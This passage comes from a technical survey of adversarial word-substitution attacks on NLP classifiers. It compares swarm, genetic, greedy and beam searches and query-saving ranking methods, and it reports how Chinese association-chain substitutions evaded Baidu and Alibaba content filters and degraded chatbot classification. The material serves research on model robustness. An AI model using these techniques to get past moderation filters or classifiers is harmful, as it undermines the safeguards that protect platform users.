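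The version in TextAttack does much more to mutate a particle. It submits every allowed single-word replacement to the target model and keeps the best substitute for each word. It then picks one word at random, with probability proportional to the gain from its best substitute. This step is marked "very slow" in a code comment.

For a 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word, creating the starting swarm takes about 100 queries, because all the particles start from the same text and share its scores. Once the particles differ, each needs its own scores. If every particle has one changed word, about 54 of the 60 mutate in an iteration, and each tests 95 replacements across its other 19 words. This takes about 5,130 queries, unless the program reuses the scores of texts it has already submitted. Full greedy search could change all 20 words with 1,051 queries, and the genetic attack by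 Alzantot and colleagues could finish all its generations with fewer than 5,000. With 11 substitutes per word, one swarm iteration would take more than 11,000 queries.

The queries provide a direct measurement of which replacements work, which the genetic attack lacks. In the toy review, choosing words in proportion to their gains puts "lengthy" in about 49% of the starting particles, "slow" in 37% and "lousy" in 14%. PWWS ranks words using similar information, but the swarm attack measures it again for each particle as the text changes.

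Choosing words by their gain can miss replacements that work only together. In the earlier example, where "slow" and "lengthy" help only as a pair, only "movie" has a positive gain, so all 60 particles start with it. If the attack may change only two words, no particle can reach the pair that flips the label. The genetic attack, which chooses words without first measuring their gains, would probably find that pair.

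Moving a particle can break constraints, as crossover can. TextAttack retries a failed move up to 20 times and then leaves the particle where it was.

### Swarm size, iteration limit and substitutes

Zang and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets, using 60 particles and at most 20 iterations. Against BERT, SememePSO succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews, 91.2% of SST-2 sentences and 78.9% of SNLI pairs. It changed 3.7%, 8.2% and 11.7% of the words, respectively.

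The researchers compared the swarm with the genetic algorithm at different iteration limits and population sizes. The swarm succeeded more often in every setting, and its lead was clearest when the search had few iterations or a small population. They concluded that the swarm was more efficient.

That conclusion is only partly justified, because searches with the same number of iterations and members can use different numbers of queries. If Zang and colleagues' program scores every replacement before a mutation, as TextAttack's does, even a tiny swarm tests every position in the text in a single iteration. It would then do well under tight limits on iterations and members even if moving towards the best solutions found so far contributed nothing. A test of the movement itself would compare the full swarm with one whose particles only mutate, using the same number of queries for both.

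SememePSO's success also comes partly from its substitutes. HowNet supplied about 11 to 14 substitutes per word, while the other sources supplied only 3 to 4. Zang and colleagues replace only content words, mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They look up each word in its dictionary form, which finds more substitutes, and then restore the ending to keep the grammar correct.

The substitutions vary in quality. In "The movie's biggest is its complete and utter lack of tension", replacing "lack" with "dearth" changed BERT's or the recurrent network's prediction from negative to positive without changing the meaning. The substitutions in an IMDB review were less natural, changing "the best oliver stone flick" to "the bestest oliver stone flick" and "Full of dread" to "Ample of dread".

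Switching from the filtered embeddings to HowNet raised the swarm's success rate against BERT on SST-2 from 74.4% to 91.2%. Zang and colleagues also gave the genetic algorithm more substitutes by letting each mutation consider 20 neighbours instead of eight, at up to twice the distance, and keep ten instead of four. Its success rate in the same setting rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, though people judged that fewer of the texts kept their original label. Much of the gap between the two complete attacks therefore came from the available words rather than the search.

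Zang and colleagues also tested whether texts that fooled one model would fool another. BERT correctly classified 75.8% of the IMDB texts that SememePSO had made against a recurrent network, compared with 77.3% for PWWS and 81.9% for the genetic attack, so slightly more of the SememePSO texts transferred than the PWWS texts. The order reversed when they gave the recurrent network SNLI texts made against BERT. Its accuracy was 46.9% for SememePSO and 45.2% for PWWS.

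### LEAP

Xiao and colleagues developed LEAP to make the swarm faster and less likely to get stuck. It differs from Zang and colleagues' search in three main ways.

First, LEAP draws many of the starting velocities from a Lévy flight, a random walk that mixes short steps with occasional very long ones. Xiao and colleagues expect this to spread the particles over more of the search space.

LEAP also gives each particle its own inertia, where Zang and colleagues use one value for the whole swarm. In TextAttack's version, a particle with a below-average score s gets

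ω = 0.2 + 0.6 · (s − s_min)/(s_avg − s_min),

where s_min and s_avg are the lowest and the average score. All other particles get a random value between 0.5 and 0.8. The worst particle therefore has an inertia of 0.2 and forgets most of its old velocity. TextAttack takes both reference scores from the starting swarm and never updates them, so as the search progresses fewer particles count as below average, and the inertia becomes mostly random.

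Finally, LEAP's mutation is greedy. For each particle that mutates, it tests the replacements at every position and always takes the best, which is one round of full greedy search.

Xiao and colleagues tested LEAP on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and an LSTM, using film reviews, news and lines of poetry. LEAP succeeded on an average of 79.1% of texts, compared with 73.0% for Zang and colleagues' attack. The table shows the results against BERT on AG News as Xiao and colleagues added the three changes one at a time.

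| Version | Success rate | Words changed | Seconds per successful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zang and colleagues' attack | 69.6% | 24.4% | 177.8 |
| With Lévy flights | 71.2% | 17.8% | 123.0 |
| With adaptive inertia as well | 77.8% | 15.8% | 99.7 |
| With greedy mutation as well (LEAP) | 81.2% | 15.7% | 70.2 |

Adaptive inertia brought the largest gain in success, and the step labelled Lévy flights brought the largest saving in time. But that step probably also changed the source of substitutes, since LEAP uses WordNet and Zang and colleagues' attack uses HowNet. With fewer substitutes per word, each mutation has fewer texts to score, which would save time regardless of the starting velocities. Xiao and colleagues say they rejected HowNet because its search space was too small, which contradicts Zang and colleagues' counts.

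TextAttack's code gives another reason to doubt that the Lévy flights matter. It gives all the words in a particle the same starting velocity and turns the velocities into probabilities with a softmax over the whole sentence, so that about one word changes per move. According to a comment in the code, this matches LEAP's original program. Adding the same number to every input of a softmax leaves the output unchanged. If the velocity update follows the printed formula, the starting velocity therefore cancels out and cannot affect which words change.

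On other datasets the improvement was smaller. Against BERT on IMDB, Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 92.2% for LEAP and 91.3% for the older swarm. LEAP took about half as long, 29 seconds per successful text instead of 59. On the short lines of poetry, the success rate rose from 65.8% to 71.4%, but both attacks took about 1.4 seconds. In the paper's text, they attribute a loss of 0.3 points on the poems to greedy mutation, but their table shows a gain of 0.3 points.

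The same experiments included Wang and colleagues' improved genetic algorithm, which did about as well as Zang and colleagues' swarm on the longer texts. Against BERT, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 90.8% of IMDB reviews and 70.5% of AG News texts. It was faster than the swarm on IMDB, at 33 seconds per text, but slower on AG News, at 205 seconds. Because the two attacks use different substitutes, these results don't establish which search is better, but they don't support a general advantage for swarms.

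### Chains of association in Chinese

Huang and Chen use a swarm to search a much larger set of replacements. People who want to get past Chinese content filters often write a word in a roundabout way, relying on readers to guess it. The attack imitates this by following a chain of associations. For example, it goes from the Chinese word for "naive" to the English word, then to Chinese characters that sound like "naive" but mean "take clothes". Other links lead to a word's romanised spelling, its initials, characters that look similar, or the separate parts of a character.

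The attack first ranks the words by the effect of removing them and allows changes only to the top third. The swarm then looks for replacements with short chains, because a long chain is harder for a reader to follow. The score of a text x′ is

(1 − F_y(x′)) / L(x′),

where L(x′) is the total number of links between the original words and their replacements.

Dividing by L can lead the search away from a successful text. If two links lower the confidence in the correct label to 0.40, the score is 0.30. If one link lowers it to 0.60, the score is 0.40. With two labels, only the first text fools the model, yet the second scores higher. As Huang and Chen describe it, the search runs to its iteration limit and outputs the text with the best score, so it could discard an adversarial example it had already found.

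The swarm also moves differently. When a word's velocity triggers a change, the word becomes the global best's word with probability P, and otherwise a random neighbour in the network of associations. The inertia follows a curve instead of a straight line:

ω = ω_max − (ω_max − ω_min) · (t/t_max)².

With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the inertia would be 0.65 halfway through the search, compared with 0.5 in Zang and colleagues' schedule. P rises along a similar curve, so the swarm spends longer exploring before it gathers around the best text.

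On customer comments from Meituan, a food-delivery platform, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 93.4% to 32.8%, while an earlier greedy attack on Chinese text reduced it to 54.3%. Baidu's commercial filter recognised 96.4% of offensive posts before the attack and 25.2% after it, and Alibaba's recognised 89.8% before and 36.6% after. The greedy attack reduced Baidu's rate to 32.6%. The two attacks used different replacements, so the swarm search may not explain the difference in their results.

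Huang and Chen could not run the search on large language models, because it needs a confidence score in every iteration and the models' answers were hard to control. Instead, they generated the adversarial texts by attacking a local model and then asked two chatbots to classify them. On Meituan comments, the accuracy of Baidu's ERNIE Bot fell from 89.2% to 57.7%, and that of Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen from 84.7% to 66.5%. On offensive posts the falls were smaller, from 93.1% to 86.4% and from 92.2% to 82.7%. Huang and Chen suggest that the rest of an offensive post gives the model enough context to recognise it as offensive. Their printed prompt for this task is also confusing, since they ask for a classification into positive or negative emotions but require the answer "offensive" or "non-offensive".

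## What controlled comparisons of the search methods show

Most researchers who proposed a new search method also changed the substitutes or the constraints, so it was unclear which change had raised the success rate. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search method by running the existing methods on the same texts with the same substitutes and constraints.

### A comparison that mixes several changes

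Their examples of the problem include Jin and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

| | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB: success rate | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| IMDB: words changed | 14.7% | 5.1% |
| SNLI: success rate | 70.0% | 95.8% |
| SNLI: words changed | 23.0% | 18.0% |

TextFooler looks much better, but the two attacks filter their texts differently, and TextFooler has far more neighbours of each word to choose from.

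The table has further problems that Yoo and colleagues don't discuss. Jin and colleagues say they compared the attacks on the same target model, but the genetic attack's figures are those Alzantot and colleagues published for their own, smaller networks. Those figures also come from IMDB reviews of at most 100 words, while the reviews in Jin and colleagues' experiments averaged 215. TextFooler therefore changed about 11 words per review (5.1%) and the genetic attack at most 15 (14.7%), so the difference in word counts is proportionally much smaller than the difference in percentages.

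Yoo and colleagues mention a worse case, a 2019 attack based on Metropolis-Hastings, a random sampling method. Its inventors claimed that it beat the genetic attack, but they set no constraint to preserve the meaning of the text. The papers on PWWS and SememePSO did compare searches with the same substitutes, though each tested only a few search methods.

### The same rules for every search

Yoo and colleagues fixed three search spaces, which take substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet respectively. In all three, a substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word. The embedding and HowNet spaces also require a score of at least 0.9 on BERTScore, which compares two texts by matching up the vectors BERT computes for their words. The WordNet space instead requires a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of at least 0.9. In the embedding space, the vectors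 of the original word and its substitute must also have a similarity of at least 0.9, compared with 0.7 in TextFooler.

The targets were BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. Three search spaces for each of these five model-dataset pairs gave 15 settings. Each setting used 1,000 texts, or 500 for MR. The searches had no query limit and could replace each word only once.

Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm and the swarm with their usual 60 members and 20 iterations. They made both methods check the constraints after combining two texts, because the original programs could produce texts that a greedy search would have to reject for breaking them.

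The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp with substitutes from HowNet. The last column covers only texts that every search attacked successfully.

| Search | Success rate | Queries per successful attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% |
| Ranked by gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% |
| Ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% |
| Ranked by masking | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% |
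| PWWS order | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% |
| Full greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% |
| Beam, b = 4 | 95.0% | 10,766 | 2.5% |
| Beam, b = 8 | 95.6% | 19,810 | 2.4% |
| Genetic | 89.3% | 11,015 | 4.2% |
| Swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 6.1% |

The swarm search succeeded most often, beating the deletion ranking by 4.7 points, but it needed about 171 times as many queries. The genetic algorithm used 30 times as many queries as the deletion ranking and did worse.

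Across all 15 settings, the swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 points higher than that of beam search with a width of eight. This gain comes almost entirely from Yelp, where it averages 2.8 points, compared with 0.1 points on the short texts of MR and SNLI. The swarm used 6.3 times as many queries on average, excluding one setting where it needed 1,248 and beam search needed 18. The median ratio is only 3.7, because the highest ratios come from short texts on which beam search needs very few queries.

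Widening the beam from one to eight raised the success rate in every setting, by 2.1 points on average, and took 1.6 to 6.8 times as many queries. Full greedy search was therefore close to the best results of any method on most texts.

The search space affected success more than the search method did. Against BERT on Yelp, deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts with embeddings, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a range of 58 points. Within each space, the best and worst search methods differed by at most 24 points.

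Tighter constraints can sharply reduce an attack's success rate. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler succeeded on about 87% of MR sentences. Yoo and colleagues used the same kind of ranking and the same embeddings, but with stricter similarity thresholds, and their attack succeeded on 17.0%. No search in their benchmark got above 21.8% in that setting, so none of them made up for the substitutes that the thresholds excluded.

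The largest model attacked in the benchmark was BERT-base, so the results do not show how the same searches would compare on present-day large language models.

### Text length and query limits

Yelp reviews are about seven times as long as MR sentences. The next table shows how much the number of queries used to attack BERT grew from MR to Yelp when substitutes came from HowNet.

| Search | Queries on MR | Queries on Yelp | Growth |
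|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by deletion | 59 | 364 | 6 times |
| Full greedy | 214 | 3,668 | 17 times |
| Beam, b = 8 | 632 | 19,810 | 31 times |
| Genetic | 1,670 | 11,015 | 7 times |
| Swarm | 2,039 | 62,346 | 31 times |

Yoo and colleagues found that the number of queries grew in proportion to text length for ranked search and to the square of text length for full greedy and beam search, as the worst-case formulas predict. The genetic algorithm has the same query limit at any length, but it usually needs more generations to succeed on long texts.

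Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query limits, up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the other two datasets. On Yelp and MR, the ranked searches reached fairly high success rates after few queries, but full greedy and beam search overtook them at higher limits. The genetic algorithm and the swarm succeeded less often.

Full greedy search starts slowly because it must query the model with every allowed replacement before making its first change. PWWS masks each word once and tries every substitute once before it changes anything, so its 1,300 queries imply that a typical Yelp review had roughly a thousand allowed replacements. An attack that ranks words by deletion has usually finished within that many queries.

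On SNLI, full greedy search can need fewer queries than the deletion ranking, and it succeeded slightly more often with all three sources of substitutes. PWWS is also inefficient on short texts. It used more queries than full greedy search in eight of the nine settings with MR or SNLI and beat its success rate in only one. On Yelp, PWWS used about a quarter to a half as many queries as full greedy search and came within five points of its success rate, so Yoo and colleagues' doubts about its usefulness apply less to long texts.

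They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences. For an attacker who wants the highest success rate on long texts, however many queries that takes, they recommend beam search or the swarm. They don't say how to choose between those two, but beam search changes far fewer words. In a 152-word review, the percentages in the first results table come to about four changed words for beam search, eight for the deletion ranking and nine for the swarm.

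The texts from the beam were also closer to ordinary English, at least as measured by perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. In the same setting, the beam raised perplexity by 21%, deletion ranking by 46% and the swarm by 62%. On SNLI, where one replacement is often enough, the searches differed much less. With HowNet substitutes, all except random order and gradient ranking changed between 5.0% and 5.8% of the words.

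The large number of words changed by the swarm is surprising, because Zang and colleagues did not find this in their experiments. On IMDB with substitutes from HowNet, their swarm changed 3.7% of the words and their greedy search changed 4.0%. Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack's version of the swarm, whose movement rule differs from the published one, which may partly explain the different results.

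### Does the order of the words matter?

Jin and colleagues tested what word-importance ranking contributes to TextFooler by attacking words in random order instead. They kept the substitutes and the share of changed words the same.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy before | After ranked attack | After random-order attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
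| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

On MR, the attack's success rate fell from about 87% to 21% without the word-importance ranking, and Jin and colleagues concluded that the attack is ineffective without it. But in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, random order came within one point of the deletion ranking in 7 of 15 settings and was slightly ahead in one of those.

The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues fixed the number of changes and Yoo and colleagues did not. Suppose one word in a 20-word sentence decides the label, and every word has a substitute. An attack that can change only three words, chosen at random, has a 15% chance of reaching the decisive word. An attack that can continue through the whole sentence always reaches it, after changing about ten other words on average. An attack that ranks the decisive word first succeeds with one change in both cases.

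BERT-Attack also limits the share of words it may change, and it too did much worse when it replaced words in random order. Without such a limit, a poor ordering mainly makes the attack change more words. Yoo and colleagues found this against BERT on MR with WordNet substitutes. Random order succeeded almost as often as the deletion ranking (53.4% against 54.0%) but changed 17.3% of the words, compared with 14.6% for the deletion ranking and 10.3% for full greedy search.

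The order in which words are replaced can affect success even without an explicit limit on replacements. When the changed text must keep a minimum similarity to the original, each unnecessary replacement uses up part of the permitted difference. This may explain why random order fell almost 20 points behind the deletion ranking on Yelp with HowNet substitutes. With WordNet substitutes, the difference was less than one point in all five settings. WordNet offers few substitutes, so both orders probably end up trying much the same replacements.

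Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (*PARSE*, 2022) found a larger benefit from ranking. They attacked an LSTM and a convolutional network on 500 texts each from MR and Yelp, with substitutes from HowNet and ordinary GloVe embeddings. They required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word and to keep sentence similarity above 90%. The deletion ranking beat random order in all eight settings, by 11 to 17 points on MR and 5 to 15 on Yelp.

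Zhan and colleagues also tested how stable the rankings are. They ranked the words by masking, deleted the least important word and ranked the rest again. On average across three networks, this changed the word in 45.5% of the ranking positions on MR and 72.4% on Yelp. They blame this instability for the poor results of ranked search.

The percentages probably make the problem look worse than it is. If one word moves from tenth place to second, the eight words it passes each move down by one, so nine positions now hold a different word. Zhan and colleagues observe that most of the changes are swaps between words of similar importance. Replacing the fifth-ranked word before the fourth makes little difference to an attack, especially if it will replace both.

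### Is genetic search better than greedy search?

Zang and colleagues tested three search methods with three sources of substitute words. Against BERT, the genetic algorithm succeeded much more often than greedy search, particularly on IMDB.

| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered embeddings | Greedy | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Filtered embeddings | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
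| Filtered embeddings | Swarm | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| WordNet | Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Greedy | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | Swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The table leaves out the genetic algorithm with HowNet because its printed results look like a copying error. They are identical to those of the swarm with embeddings for both target models and all three datasets. The HowNet row is more likely to be the wrong one, because if it were right, the genetic algorithm would have done worse against BERT on SST-2 and SNLI with HowNet than with WordNet, although HowNet supplies about four times as many substitutes.

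An earlier version of the paper supports this reading. It reports 92.6% for the genetic algorithm and 94.6% for the swarm in tests on film-review sentences with HowNet substitutes, so the swarm's lead with HowNet may be much smaller than in the printed row.

Yoo and colleagues judged the genetic algorithm less favourably. It had a higher success rate than beam search with width eight in only one of the 15 settings and used more queries in 11. They also write in their summary that it is often worse than simple greedy methods in both success and speed.

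Much of the disagreement arises because the papers use "greedy" for different methods. Zang and colleagues use the greedy search from PWWS, which follows a ranking. In Yoo and colleagues' results, the genetic algorithm beat both PWWS and the deletion ranking in 14 of 15 settings each, by an average of 1.9 and 5.8 points respectively. It also beat full greedy search in all nine settings with short texts, though it used 5 to 15 times as many queries. On Yelp, full greedy search did better in five of the six settings.

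The two studies' most similar tests attacked BERT on short film reviews with WordNet substitutes, and the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in both. Zang and colleagues found 78.4% for the genetic algorithm and 64.6% for greedy search. Yoo and colleagues found 65.6% for the genetic algorithm and 58.2% for PWWS.

The studies' results differ more on long texts. With WordNet substitutes, the genetic algorithm's lead was 19.9 points on Zang and colleagues' IMDB reviews and 3.9 on Yoo and colleagues' Yelp reviews. Zang and colleagues used only texts of 10 to 100 words, in which a genetic algorithm that picks words at random is more likely to find the important ones than in a typical Yelp review. Yoo and colleagues also required high sentence similarity, which can rule out a child that combines replacements from two parents.

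Zang and colleagues' 25% cap on changed words probably matters less on IMDB, where successful greedy attacks with WordNet changed only 4.5% of the words. On SNLI, the cap allows two changes in an eight-word hypothesis. This leaves the genetic algorithm little to combine, and it led greedy search with WordNet by only 3.3 points. The SNLI success rates are also hard to compare across the two studies, because SNLI has three labels and Zang and colleagues required a particular wrong label, whereas Yoo and colleagues accepted either wrong one.

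The version of PWWS used may also have affected the results. The published version chooses each word's substitute once, from its effect on the original text. Yoo and colleagues' version chooses the substitute again when the search reaches the word. If the model is almost certain of its original prediction, all the substitutes have tiny effects and the early choice may be poor. Zang and colleagues' results would fit this explanation if they used the published version, because on IMDB the genetic algorithm's lead with WordNet was 19.9 points against BERT but only 8.3 against an LSTM.

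The genetic algorithm did better in the rerun by Zhan and colleagues. On MR it had the highest success rate in all four settings, beating full greedy search by 5 to 11 percentage points and the beam of width eight by 2 to 7. For example, against the LSTM with HowNet substitutes, it succeeded on 88.4% of texts, compared with 81.7% for full greedy search and 83.7% for the beam. On Yelp, the genetic algorithm and full greedy search were within one point of each other.

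The two benchmarks' results on MR differ mainly for greedy search. In the corresponding setting, Yoo and colleagues report 88.6% for the genetic algorithm, almost the same as Zhan and colleagues, but 87.6% for full greedy search. It is unclear why, but each team trained its own networks, and they probably attacked different texts.

The genetic algorithm also used many more queries on MR, between 2,579 and 3,387 per text, compared with 566 to 1,581 for beam search. Neither benchmark tested a beam wide enough to use as many queries as the genetic algorithm, so part of the genetic algorithm's advantage on MR may come from testing more candidate texts.

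The swarm search was impractical on long texts. In both Yelp settings with GloVe substitutes, Zhan and colleagues stopped it after a week, when it had finished 224 and 168 of the 500 texts. With HowNet substitutes, the swarm search took 3.7 days to attack the LSTM, while the deletion ranking took 16 minutes and had a success rate only 5 percentage points lower.

### Replacing the search in published attacks

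Zhan and colleagues also changed only the search in BAE, DeepWordBug and TextBugger (a 2018 attack that misspells or replaces words). All three attacks ranked words by deletion in this test. The target was DistilBERT on MR. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the number of queries per text.

| Attack | Ranked by deletion | Full greedy | Beam, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 69.8%, 51 | 83.7%, 312 | 87.2%, 1,185 |
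| BAE | 63.8%, 58 | 71.3%, 234 | 76.3%, 642 |
| DeepWordBug | 77.3%, 36 | 85.9%, 142 | 92.3%, 518 |

Beam search raised the success rate of each attack by 12 to 17 points. With the deletion ranking, the best and worst attacks differed by 13.5 points, so changing the search had about as large an effect as changing the attack. BAE was the weakest of the three attacks when all used the same search, but BAE with full greedy search did slightly better than TextBugger with its ranking. A study that introduced BAE's substitutes together with full greedy search could have reported an improvement over TextBugger that came entirely from the search.

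## Reducing the number of queries

Each query takes time and money, and a long run of nearly identical texts may reveal the attack. Commercial services from Google and Amazon return scores, but time and cost limit how many queries an attacker can make, as Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) note in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*. If a service accepted 60 queries a minute, TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries for an IMDB review would take about 19 minutes. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) gives avoiding suspicion as the reason to use fewer queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still describes the number of queries as an obstacle to using such attacks in practice.

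### Where the queries go

A greedy attack in ranked order uses queries for ranking and for replacement. If a text has W words and the attack tries T substitutes at each of r positions, ranking by deletion takes W + 1 queries and testing the substitutes takes r · T, for a total of

(W + 1) + r · T.

Ranking accounts for more than half of the queries when the share of words the attack visits, r/W, is below about 1/T. If an attack visits 13 words of a 215-word review, ranking takes 216 queries, out of a total of 281 with five substitutes per word or 866 with 50. In the published IMDB results, ranking took about a fifth of TextFooler's queries and nearly half of BERT-Attack's.

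Ranking words without querying the model can save at most the share of queries that an attack uses for ranking, unless the new order is also better. PWWS uses almost all of its queries for ranking, so a new method will usually save more compared with PWWS than with TextFooler.

### Importance learned from another model

Explain2Attack, the method of Hossam and colleagues, ranks words without querying the target model. The attacker trains a separate model on similar texts, for instance Yelp reviews for an attack on a film-review classifier. One part of this model, the selector, picks a fixed number of words from each text, and a second part predicts the label from those words alone. Training therefore favours picking the words that best predict the label. The attacker then discards the second part, uses the selector's raw scores as importance scores, and replaces words as TextFooler does.

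Against BERT on IMDB, dropping the word-importance ranking lowered the average number of queries from 980.5 to 873.5. The attack was no less successful, leaving BERT with an accuracy of 11.3%, compared with 11.9% for TextFooler. Dropping the ranking should have saved about 216 queries but saved only 107. The attack changed 22.0 words per review instead of 18.7, and the extra replacements probably account for the difference. On the short MR texts, the number of queries rose slightly, from 181.6 to 184.1.

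Hossam and colleagues also report that queries per changed word fell from 52.5 to 39.7 on IMDB. That ratio is a poor measure of efficiency, because it also falls when an attack changes more words than it needs to.

The method assumes that word importance transfers between models and between subjects, so a word that matters in a restaurant review also matters in a film review. Hossam and colleagues report results only for the training dataset that worked best for each target. An outside attacker would have to guess which dataset that was or use queries to find out.

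### Attention and hashing

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, also take scores from another model, but combine them with measurements on the target. One pass through the other model gives every word an attention weight α_i without querying the target. The weight determines how much the word contributes to that model's representation of the text. To attack an IMDB classifier, they train the other model on Yelp.

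The attack then estimates how much a substitute for each word could achieve. PWWS does this by querying the target with every substitute. Maheshwary and colleagues avoid this by using locality-sensitive hashing, which usually puts similar vectors in the same group. For each word, the attack works as follows.

1. It puts each allowed substitute into the text and turns the resulting texts into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder.
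2. It draws five random directions and gives each vector five binary digits, one per direction. A digit is 1 if the vector's dot product with that direction is zero or positive, and 0 otherwise.
3. It groups the texts that have the same five digits. It does this for 15 sets of directions and keeps the set that produces the fewest groups.
4. It queries the target with one random text from each group and records the largest fall in confidence, P_i.

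The attack scores the importance of word i as α_i · P_i. It groups the word's substitutes by their hash digits and queries one substitute from each group, so five substitutes in two groups take two queries, where PWWS would make five. Two vectors at an angle θ get the same five digits with probability (1 − θ/π)^5, which is about 75% at 10 degrees.

Testing one random text from each group saves queries only if the texts in a group affect the target similarly. The encoder groups texts by meaning, but synonym attacks work because a classifier can respond differently to words with the same meaning. The tested text may therefore be much weaker than another substitute in its group. The attack still needs at least one query for every word that has a substitute.

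Against BERT on IMDB, the attack needed 563 queries when it used the same substitutes as PWWS, which needed 1,584. It had a success rate of 96.4%, compared with 97.5% for PWWS, and changed 7.5% of the words, compared with 5.2%. With TextFooler's substitutes, it needed 750 queries and had a success rate of 98.4%, while TextFooler needed 1,130 queries and had a success rate of 98.8%.

Maheshwary and colleagues also removed parts of the ranking. These are the results against BERT on IMDB with the PWWS substitutes.

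| Order of words | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

The full ranking raised the success rate and reduced the number of changed words, but random order, which uses no ranking, needed the fewest queries. It is puzzling that ranking by attention alone needed more queries than random order, since that ranking takes no queries and led to fewer changes. This version may still have tested every substitute while ranking.

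### Reusing a word's score

With an ordinary ranking, the attacker scores words afresh for every text, even though the same words keep coming up. CRank scores a word after replacing the rest of the text with a fixed number of masks on either side. The score then depends only on the word, so the attacker can store it and reuse it for later texts.

In the toy classifier, where a mask has weight 0, the probability of "negative" is always 0.525 for "awful" among masks, 0.401 for "dull" and 0.354 for "tedious". This order matches the deletion ranking because each word has a fixed weight. In a real network, a word's importance depends on context. "Bad" counts against a film in most reviews but not in "not bad", yet CRank would give it the same score in both cases.

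In tests on convolutional and recurrent networks with SST-2, AG News and IMDB, CRank reduced the average number of queries by about 75%, from 102 to 25, while the success rate fell from 67% to 66%. Those attacks altered characters instead of trying lists of synonyms, so ranking probably accounted for most of the original queries. CRank would eliminate a smaller share of the queries in an attack that tries 50 substitutes per word. The reduction also depends on attacking many texts, because a single text has few repeated words.

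### Finding a word by halving

In *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, Ghosh and Rusert (2024) look for influential words without testing each one. BinarySelect queries the target with the first half of the text removed, then with the second half removed. It keeps the half whose removal lowers the target's confidence more and repeats the process on that half until one word is left.

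After s splits, W/2^s words remain. One word remains when 2^s = W, so the search needs s = log₂W splits. Each split takes two queries, which gives

2 · log₂W

queries in total. For a 215-word review this is about 16, compared with 215 for deleting each word. Ghosh and Rusert measured an average of 17.2 on IMDB, compared with 230.6 for deletion.

Halving is certain to find the most influential word if no other word matters. Otherwise, several weaker words in one half can together outweigh a stronger word in the other. In the toy review, removing "A dull, tedious" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.870 to 0.525, while removing "film with awful pacing" lowers it only to 0.599. The search therefore continues in the first half and ends at "dull", although "awful" has the highest deletion score. Halving also removes much more text at once than deleting a single word does, so more of the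 fall in confidence may come from the unfamiliar input.

On IMDB, Ghosh and Rusert compared the first ten words found by halving with the deletion ranking. In 583 of 1,000 reviews, the ten words did not include the word ranked highest by deletion. The same was true for 255 of 1,000 AG News texts, which are shorter.

To find more words, BinarySelect stores the scores of the segments already tested and continues from the most promising one. Finding ten words took 57 queries on IMDB. But separating all W words takes W − 1 splits, or 2W − 2 queries, nearly twice as many as deletion. The method therefore relies on a few word changes being enough.

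The table compares the two ways of choosing words, both using the same WordNet substitutes. Each cell gives the number of queries followed by the target's accuracy after the attack.

| Target and dataset | Limit on changes | Deletion | BinarySelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 15 words | 222, 47.2% | 150, 52.6% |
| BERT, IMDB | 15 words | 317, 54.4% | 173, 70.0% |
| BERT, AG News | 15 words | 125, 62.6% | 127, 64.4% |
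| DistilBERT, IMDB | None | 407, 3.4% | 526, 3.8% |

On Yelp, BinarySelect used 32% fewer queries, but the success rate fell from about 53% to 47%. On IMDB, it used 45% fewer, and the success rate fell from about 44% to 28%. Without a limit on changes, it needed more queries than deletion because the attack went on to words that took many queries to find.

Ghosh and Rusert estimate that an attacker who knew in advance how many words each text required could choose between the methods and need only 341 queries in the last setting. They tried using the target's confidence in the original text to make that choice, but this took at least 419 queries, more than deletion alone.

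### Sentences first, and a test on Llama 3

A later method uses halving only where it saves queries. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, remove one sentence at a time to find the most influential one, then delete single words within it. If that sentence is longer than a tenth of the text, they first split it further. This assumes that the most useful words are in the most influential sentence.

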